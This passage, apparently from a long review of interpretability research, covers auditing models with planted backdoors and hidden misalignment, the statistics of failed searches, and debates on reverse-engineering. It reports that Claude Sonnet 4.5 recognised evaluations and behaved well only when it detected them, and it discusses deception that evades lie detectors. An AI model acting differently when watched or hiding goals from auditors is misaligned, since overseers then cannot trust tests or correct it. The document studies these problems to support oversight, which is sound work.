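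Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on a task with a direct safety use, detecting harmful intent in user prompts. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on prompts that differed from the training prompts. There was reason to expect the opposite, because a probe might learn quirks of its training data, whereas a latent that really represented harmful intent should also activate on it in unfamiliar prompts. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

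In December 2025, the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had made a broader shift away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards solving specific safety problems directly, with measurable results.

These negative results are stronger evidence against the usefulness of current dictionaries than against the existence of features. An autoencoder computes its latents from the activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack. With enough reliable labels, a probe on the raw activations should do about as well as one on the latents, or better. Latents can help only by making the relevant information easier to find, and they may lose some of it through reconstruction error or absorption.

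The tests also assume that a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few recognisable concepts. This may be false for harmful intent. Requests for help with a weapon, a scam and a break-in may share little except many weak cues, which a probe can combine. In that case, even a dictionary that perfectly matched the network's features might not produce a better detector.

A positive result would have needed another control, because Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with frozen random parts come close to ordinary ones at identifying concepts and, in some cases, at editing facts.

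### Neurons chosen from their descriptions

In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap tested whether people could use a model's own neurons without training a dictionary or collecting labels. For each task, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons from open-weight models based on the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description, and a J-lens reading of what it adds to the output.

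The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, which looks for passages that resemble a given description or example. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Search is the fairer baseline for judging the descriptions, because it doesn't need labelled examples either. The trained classifiers are the better baseline for someone who already has labels and only wants the best detector.

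A neuron can have an accurate description and still be a poor detector of harm. For example, a neuron that fires on explosives would respond to both a request for a bomb recipe and a history of mining. Detecting harm is a different task from predicting whether a neuron will fire, which Tigges and colleagues did using descriptions, because people defined the category of harmful text and it may not match any neuron.

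To steer behaviour, Shone and Dunlap added a neuron's output vector to the residual stream, which worked about as well as trained methods. This looks much better than AxBench's result for latents, but the models and tasks were different. Shone and Dunlap's selection method probably also helped, because they looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as the text that activates it, whereas descriptions of latents usually come only from the activating text.

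Someone searching the automated descriptions for "John" would miss the neuron that promotes the name. As Shone and Dunlap explain, this neuron promotes "John" only when its activation is negative, so adding its output vector would probably make the name less likely.

### Finding behaviours planted in a model

Auditing tests have a known answer, like the experiments with planted features. Researchers finetune a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor who doesn't know what it is has to find it. Shone and Dunlap tried this with three kinds of model:

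- Models with a backdoor behave differently when a particular trigger appears in the prompt.
- Models with emergent misalignment misbehave in many situations after training on a narrow set of bad examples.
- Models affected by subliminal learning have picked up a trait from another model's outputs, even though those outputs seem unrelated to it.

Researchers compared each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original to find the neurons behind the new behaviour. They used these neurons to build auditing methods that work from the weights, and the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Finetuning also reused functions that neurons had learned in pretraining, so a description of a neuron in the original model can remain informative after finetuning.

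The auditor had the original model for comparison, which narrows the search a great deal. No such comparison would be possible for a behaviour that developed during the original training. The result is therefore good evidence that neurons can help explain a known change to a model, but weaker evidence that an auditor could find any hidden behaviour without an earlier version to compare.

An auditor may also benefit from explanations that don't describe individual units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector into a written explanation, and another to rebuild the vector from that text. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly require the explanation to be readable or true.

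AI agents given these explanations outperformed baselines on a benchmark in which they investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Some succeeded without seeing the data used to misalign it. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the explanations also revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with other methods, which was necessary because a plausible explanation can still be false.

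Work of this kind is now a priority at Anthropic. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted from trying to decompose models fully towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include recent incidents of unwanted behaviour and the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These reasons make results more urgent but don't imply that a full decomposition is impossible.

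An audit can succeed even if most of the explanations are incomplete or wrong. Suppose an auditor investigates 50 neuron descriptions, 45 of them reveal nothing useful, and the other five point to a backdoor. The auditor can confirm the backdoor by running the model with the trigger, and has only lost time on the other 45. But the same descriptions would be a poor basis for declaring another model safe, because its hidden behaviour might depend on something that none of them mention.

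## What a failed search says about an explanation

When an auditor finds no trace of a hidden behaviour, the model may not have it, or the auditor may have missed it. The same doubt applies to a failed search for a latent, a neuron or a circuit. How much the failure should lower confidence that the structure exists depends on how often the search would have found it if it were there, and researchers seldom know how often that is.

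### Four causes of a failed search

Suppose a researcher believes that a language model represents sarcasm, looks for a sarcasm latent in a dictionary and finds none. There are four possible causes:

| Cause | In this example | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| No such structure | nothing in the model tracks sarcasm | sensitive tools find nothing, with plenty of examples and several kinds of unit |
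| Wrong unit of analysis | several latents track sarcasm together | a group of latents detects sarcasm, but no single direction does |
| Tool too weak | the model has a direction for sarcasm, but the autoencoder didn't learn it | a probe finds the direction, or the tool also misses planted features |
| Concept too rare in the data | the text contains hardly any sarcasm | a count of examples, or a new search on text written to be sarcastic |

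Rarity is the easiest cause to check. If a concept appears once in 10 million tokens, a random sample of 2 million tokens has an 18% chance of containing it. A researcher can write new examples and search again, but this won't help if the autoencoder's training data didn't include the concept. That may be why some rare chemical elements had no latent in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries.

A weak tool is hard to recognise because the usual scores can still look good. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that an autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the model's loss by only a small fraction of a unit. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is also much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, so a graph of raw losses can make a poor autoencoder look adequate.

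In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind gives an example of how a search can use the wrong unit. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a similar internal variable, someone who read only the passages that activate it would probably find no pattern, even though the variable had a simple role in the computation. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* raises the more basic problem that a network might not "truly" be running one clean algorithm, although people often define features as the building blocks of the algorithm it runs.

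A linear probe can help distinguish these causes. If it detects sarcasm along a single direction, the autoencoder probably missed that direction. If only a combination of several directions works, the researcher was probably looking for the wrong unit. Either way, the researcher has to intervene on the network to check whether it uses what the probe found.

The absence of structure is the hardest cause to establish, since it is only a good explanation once the other three have become unlikely.

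### The updating rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in confidence. Let p be the confidence in a claim before the search. The detection rate d is the chance that the search succeeds if the claim is true, and the false-alarm rate f is the chance that it succeeds if the claim is false. After a failure,

confidence = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

and after a success,

confidence = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

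The rates in this table are invented, and confidence starts at 50% in every row:

| Detection rate d | False-alarm rate f | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 100% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 100% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 51% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 92% | 30% |

A failed search barely lowers confidence if the method finds only a quarter of what exists, but it nearly settles the question if the method finds 90%. A successful search can be just as uninformative. A test with d = 0.9 and f = 0.85 detects most real structure but also passes most false claims, so passing it raises confidence by only one percentage point. Passing the test in the bottom row raises confidence far more, even though that test misses more real structure.

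Confidence after a failed search could be 43% or 9% depending on d, and confidence after a success could be 51% or 92% depending on f. Someone who hasn't measured the relevant rate can guess it, but the conclusion then depends on the guess as much as on the experiment.

Repeating a search may not help much either. If three searches with d = 0.25 fail independently, confidence falls from 50% to 30%. But suppose d is 0.25 because only a quarter of such concepts have a latent of their own, which the method always finds. A second and third search of the same dictionary will then fail whenever the first does, so confidence stays at the 43% it reached after the first failure. Changing the unit or the tool would give new information, but using more text would not.

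Researchers can estimate d by searching for planted features, and f, for the claim that training produced the structure, by searching random networks. In the more realistic of Korznikov and colleagues' simulations, dictionaries recovered between 7% and 43% of the planted features. If those rates held for a real network and there were no false alarms, failing to find a feature would lower confidence that it exists from 50% to between 48% and 36%. The drop should be larger for a common concept, because the dictionaries recovered mostly common features.

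### "This latent means X"

If a description says that a latent responds to X, the latent might instead respond to a single token, to something narrower or broader than X, or to no consistent pattern. Each of these alternatives has its own false-alarm rate, f. In control experiments, random networks earned high description scores, so f can be large for the claim that a latent reflects something learned. These experiments don't measure how often a slightly wrong description passes.

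A researcher could measure this by giving the scorer deliberately wrong descriptions that are close to the right one. Suppose correct descriptions pass a test against random text 95% of the time, and near misses, such as "European history" for a latent that fires on Gothic cathedrals, pass 80% of the time. A researcher who was 50% confident in the exact description would be only 54% confident after it passed. If the test instead used passages about other parts of European history, and correct descriptions passed 90% of the time and near misses 20%, a pass would raise that confidence from 50% to 82%.

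A failed description is evidence mainly against that description, since another attempt may succeed. This happened when Choi and colleagues generated many candidate descriptions for each neuron.

A latent's description can also leave out its role in a circuit. While studying how small Pythia models process relative clauses, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. On the examples from the whole dataset that activated them most strongly, many of these latents appeared to do something more specific. The description "plural noun" might fail a test based on those examples, even though it fairly described what the latent did in that circuit.

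### "This circuit explains behaviour Y"

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) gives an even simpler example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network therefore has two routes from input to output, and either is enough.

The usual faithfulness test sets everything outside the proposed circuit to zero. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass this test perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable. A perfect score is good evidence that a circuit can produce the behaviour, but in this network it doesn't show whether the circuit is the full account or one of two partial ones.

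The same network shows how a search for a circuit's parts can fail. If a researcher ablates only A, the output doesn't change, because B still carries the input. Ablating only B gives the same result, so testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Large networks can compensate in a similar way, which lowers the detection rate of any method that removes one part at a time.

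A different intervention distinguishes the three circuits. Suppose the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0. The real network now outputs 1. The circuit containing only B doesn't include A, so it still predicts 0 and fails. The circuit containing only A fails the corresponding test on B. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. The right intervention is obvious in this example, but in a large network, where a backup route may operate only in certain contexts, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

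A method's overall success rate can't replace its detection rate, which is how often it finds a clear mechanism when there is one. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts. That could mean every prompt had a clear mechanism and the method found a quarter of them, or that only a quarter had one and the method found them all. A failed graph would be no evidence against a clear mechanism in the first case, but would rule one out in the second. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires testing the method on prompts with a known mechanism.

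### "No sign of Z was found, so the model lacks Z"

This claim needs the highest detection rate, because the failed search is the only evidence for it. In an invented example, an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a method that never gives false alarms. If the method finds half of such goals, a failed search lowers the chance to about 5%. Lowering it to 1% would require a method that finds about 91% of them.

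The detection rate can also fall without anyone changing the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind, describes a case from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers then took the model's activations and subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated, and misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. This intervention can have side effects, so the 8% is not an exact measure of how the model would behave outside a test, but it shows that the 0% was weak evidence of good behaviour.

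Auditors can use models with planted goals to estimate the detection rate d, provided the planted goals resemble the ones they are worried about. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the risk with a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could do very well on a benchmark of such cases and still miss strategic deception, so the measured rate would be accurate only for explicit admissions.

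A search for Z may also fail because the model does Z without representing it anywhere. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls this tacit representation. A bacterium behaves as if it were trying to reproduce, but nothing inside it stands for that goal. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search many moves deep favoured it, and the reasons may not be written down in any single place. A complete list of what such a system explicitly represents could still leave out the goal or the reason.

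Smith distinguishes between showing that a model has a worrying behaviour and showing that it has none. Searching for features is a reasonable way to find worrying behaviour, since one confirmed example is enough. Declaring a model safe because its features look harmless also requires assuming that everything dangerous about it takes the form of a feature a person could recognise.

### Multiple comparisons

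Successful searches can also mislead, because researchers often run many of them. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict what the photographs showed. A scan covers so many places that some will match any pattern by chance.

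*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the dead salmon experiment with a version of BERT, a language model from 2018. Méloux and colleagues gave the model random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with how positive the reviews were. Several correlations passed the conventional threshold of p < 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

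False results can accumulate quickly. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 latents for a link with harmful requests, 10 of them have one, and the test detects 80% of real links. It will find 8 of the 10, but it will also flag about 50 of the other 990 by chance, so only about 14% of the flagged latents will have a real link.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 latents, each would have to pass p < 0.00005, and the chance of even one false result would be at most 5%. This lowers the detection rate, since some of the 8 real latents would no longer pass, so a latent's failure to pass is weaker evidence against it. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false results among the latents that pass, rather than the chance of any false result.

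### Selective reporting

Corrections only work if researchers know how many tests there were, and readers usually see only the ones that succeeded. Suppose a team tries 100 candidate explanations, 10 of which are right, using the test from the table with d = 0.6 and f = 0.05. On average, it will confirm 6 right explanations and 4 or 5 wrong ones. If the team publishes only these, about 57% of the published explanations will be right. A reader who thought each explanation had started with an even chance of being right would expect 92%.

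Choosing among tests has a similar effect on a single explanation. A team can score a circuit using different kinds of ablation, measures of the output and sets of prompts. If the team tries ten versions of the test and reports the best result, a wrong circuit has a 40% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the versions are independent. A right circuit will almost certainly pass. The published success should then raise confidence from 50% to 71%, rather than to 92%. In practice the versions overlap, so the true figure is probably between the two.

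Unpublished failures also make it impossible to calculate a detection rate. Psychology had a similar problem, and after many of its published findings failed to replicate, researchers began registering their analyses in advance. An interpretability team could similarly list the behaviours it plans to study, then report how many it explained.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats multiple comparisons as the easy case, because a standard correction accounts for them. The harder cases are results that are far better than chance but no better than what the same method achieves on a random network. The paper proposes treating an explanation as an estimate made from limited data and testing it against stated alternatives.

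The test itself is simple. A researcher applies the method to the trained network, then to B networks in which the supposed mechanism can't exist, and calculates

p-value = (1 + number of those B networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible value is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. Méloux and colleagues used 100 in three experiments with linear probes:

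- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. None was statistically distinguishable from the random versions.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random versions, and by much less than they beat the simple baseline of always choosing the most common answer.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, they kept the trained embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

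Random layers preserve much of the information in words such as "terrible", so the sentiment result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. How much this failed search counts as evidence depends on how often the test would detect a real contribution from training. The later layers showed a growing advantage over the random networks, which a larger sample might have confirmed.

Behind the test is a more general account of what an explanation is. The paper treats it as a simplified model that should give the same answers as the network to a chosen set of questions, such as what the output would be if a certain activation were set to zero. The researcher has to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and a way of measuring error. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

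L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e gives to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a large error, that kind of explanation doesn't suit the network, which corresponds to the wrong unit of analysis. If the result changes with the seed or the sample, the researcher needs more data or should report a range. If several incompatible explanations have equally small errors, the evidence doesn't single one out, and the honest result is the whole set. An explanation can also have a small error on questions that don't match the claim, as when a probe's accuracy becomes evidence that the network uses what the probe detects.

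Adding questions can reduce the number of explanations that answer all of them perfectly, but never increase it. In the network with two routes, questions about the normal output left three explanations, and adding questions about A and B separately left one. Restricting which explanations are permitted also reduces the number, but the researcher assumes that restriction rather than learning it from the network.

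Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies that the field adopted one at a time. This is their reply to researchers who would object that better methods will fix these failures without any new statistics. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. They also point out that the tests take little compute, since shuffling labels or rotating a layer's activations requires no retraining.

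Most of the recommended controls measure false alarms, not detection rates. Researchers who used only these controls would publish fewer false explanations but still wouldn't know what to conclude when a search failed.

### Smith and the strong feature hypothesis

Researchers also disagree about what partial success implies for the rest of a network. Smith considers the evidence good for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent many things as directions in activation space. In the strong version, networks represent everything this way. If each direction also has one meaning that a person can understand, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. Smith calls these two claims together the strong feature hypothesis and thinks it is probably false.

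One argument is that finding many features is weak evidence that a network contains nothing else, especially when the method can only find features. A sparse autoencoder describes any activation as a sum of directions, so it can't show that part of the network works differently. In the updating rule, its false-alarm rate for the strong hypothesis is close to 1.

Another argument is that finding a feature often only postpones the explanation. A latent for Arabic shows that the network recognises Arabic and where it records the result, but not how it recognises it. It could be checking for Arabic letters or responding to grammar, which are very different mechanisms. In a later review of the post, Smith went further and wrote that the title should have said the hypothesis "is wrong". Saying that a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it leaves unexplained how the model determines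 when to activate that feature.

The best reply, made by a commenter on the post, is that current techniques can't distinguish a network that isn't made of linear features from one whose features people can't interpret. Smith answered that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the linear model would count against the hypothesis, and gave the circular representation of the days of the week as an example. Gupta and colleagues' evidence of separate clusters has since made that example less convincing. Smith also acknowledged that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the hypothesis from almost any counterexample, though the hypothesis would then predict very little.

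### Hendrycks and Hiscott on compression

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue more broadly against reverse-engineering neural networks. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. They argue that if such a short explanation could capture what the model does, a much smaller model should have been able to do the same job. They add that compression tends to remove unusual cases, where the risks often are.

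Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past attempts to explain neural networks. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task. Those parts performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems without following each molecule.

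The compression argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which can leave out everything the behaviour doesn't depend on. For example, a formula of a few lines accounts for a much larger network that does modular addition, because many different sets of weights carry out the same calculation. We don't know how many behaviours of a large model can be explained this briefly, and the ones that are hard to explain briefly may be the ones that matter most for safety.

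The record is harder to interpret than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest. Some of their examples are failures of a tool. For instance, some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave similar results for random networks. This high false-alarm rate is a good reason to distrust the methods' successes, but it is weak evidence about whether the networks had structure to find. Other examples are failed searches, and we don't know how often those searches would find structure that was there.

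Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives a more optimistic reply. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. Researchers can run any experiment on a network, which is an advantage but doesn't guarantee simple results. Potts concedes that interpretability has not yet produced a clear success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, the company detected the problem from the model's behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without examining any circuits.

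### Nanda's case for partial understanding

Nanda accepts much of this criticism but draws a different conclusion. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that safety needs a portfolio of methods, including probes, which are simple and boring but work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and proposes judging all research by its results on objective tasks.

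The main example is the team's work with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 the team tried to reduce reconstruction error, but learned little from this about whether the dictionaries were any good. It learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. The change that exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour also required very little understanding. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not improve on it.

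On this view, a failed search matters less, because nobody is relying on a complete account. A probe that catches harmful requests is useful even if nobody knows what else the model represents. But as Méloux and colleagues point out, a good result on a task still needs a baseline and a measure of uncertainty. Success on today's models also may not carry over to later ones.

### The defence of full reverse-engineering

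Leo Gao of OpenAI makes that last weakness central to his argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. A safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning on a new kind of model, just as someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once, whereas each experiment on behaviour gives only a little information.

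Gao also sees measurable progress. A well-known 2022 circuit in GPT-2, which picks the right name to complete a sentence, contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is inexact because the researchers trained the newer models to be easy to interpret. Gao adds that randomly chosen neurons in these models are generally much less clear than those in the published circuits.

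Others defend the project on principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* expresses confidence that people can build frontier systems they understand, but the company's business depends on this.

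A commenter on the post made the strongest objection to Gao. To answer any question about a model with certainty, a person would have to understand the whole model in detail, because hidden structure elsewhere in it could invalidate the answer. A less certain answer might still be useful, but even that is difficult to get when parts of the model compensate for one another, and accepting less certain answers would make Gao's goal hard to distinguish from Nanda's.

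Gao acknowledges that every current method scores zero on the strongest existing tests of an explanation, and takes this as a reason to improve the methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott could take the same zeros as evidence that no sufficiently faithful explanation is short enough to find. Running the tests on small networks that carry out a known program would help decide between these views. If the correct explanation also scored zero there, the test would be at fault. If it scored well, the zeros on language models would mean that researchers haven't yet found explanations that good, but we still wouldn't know whether any exist.
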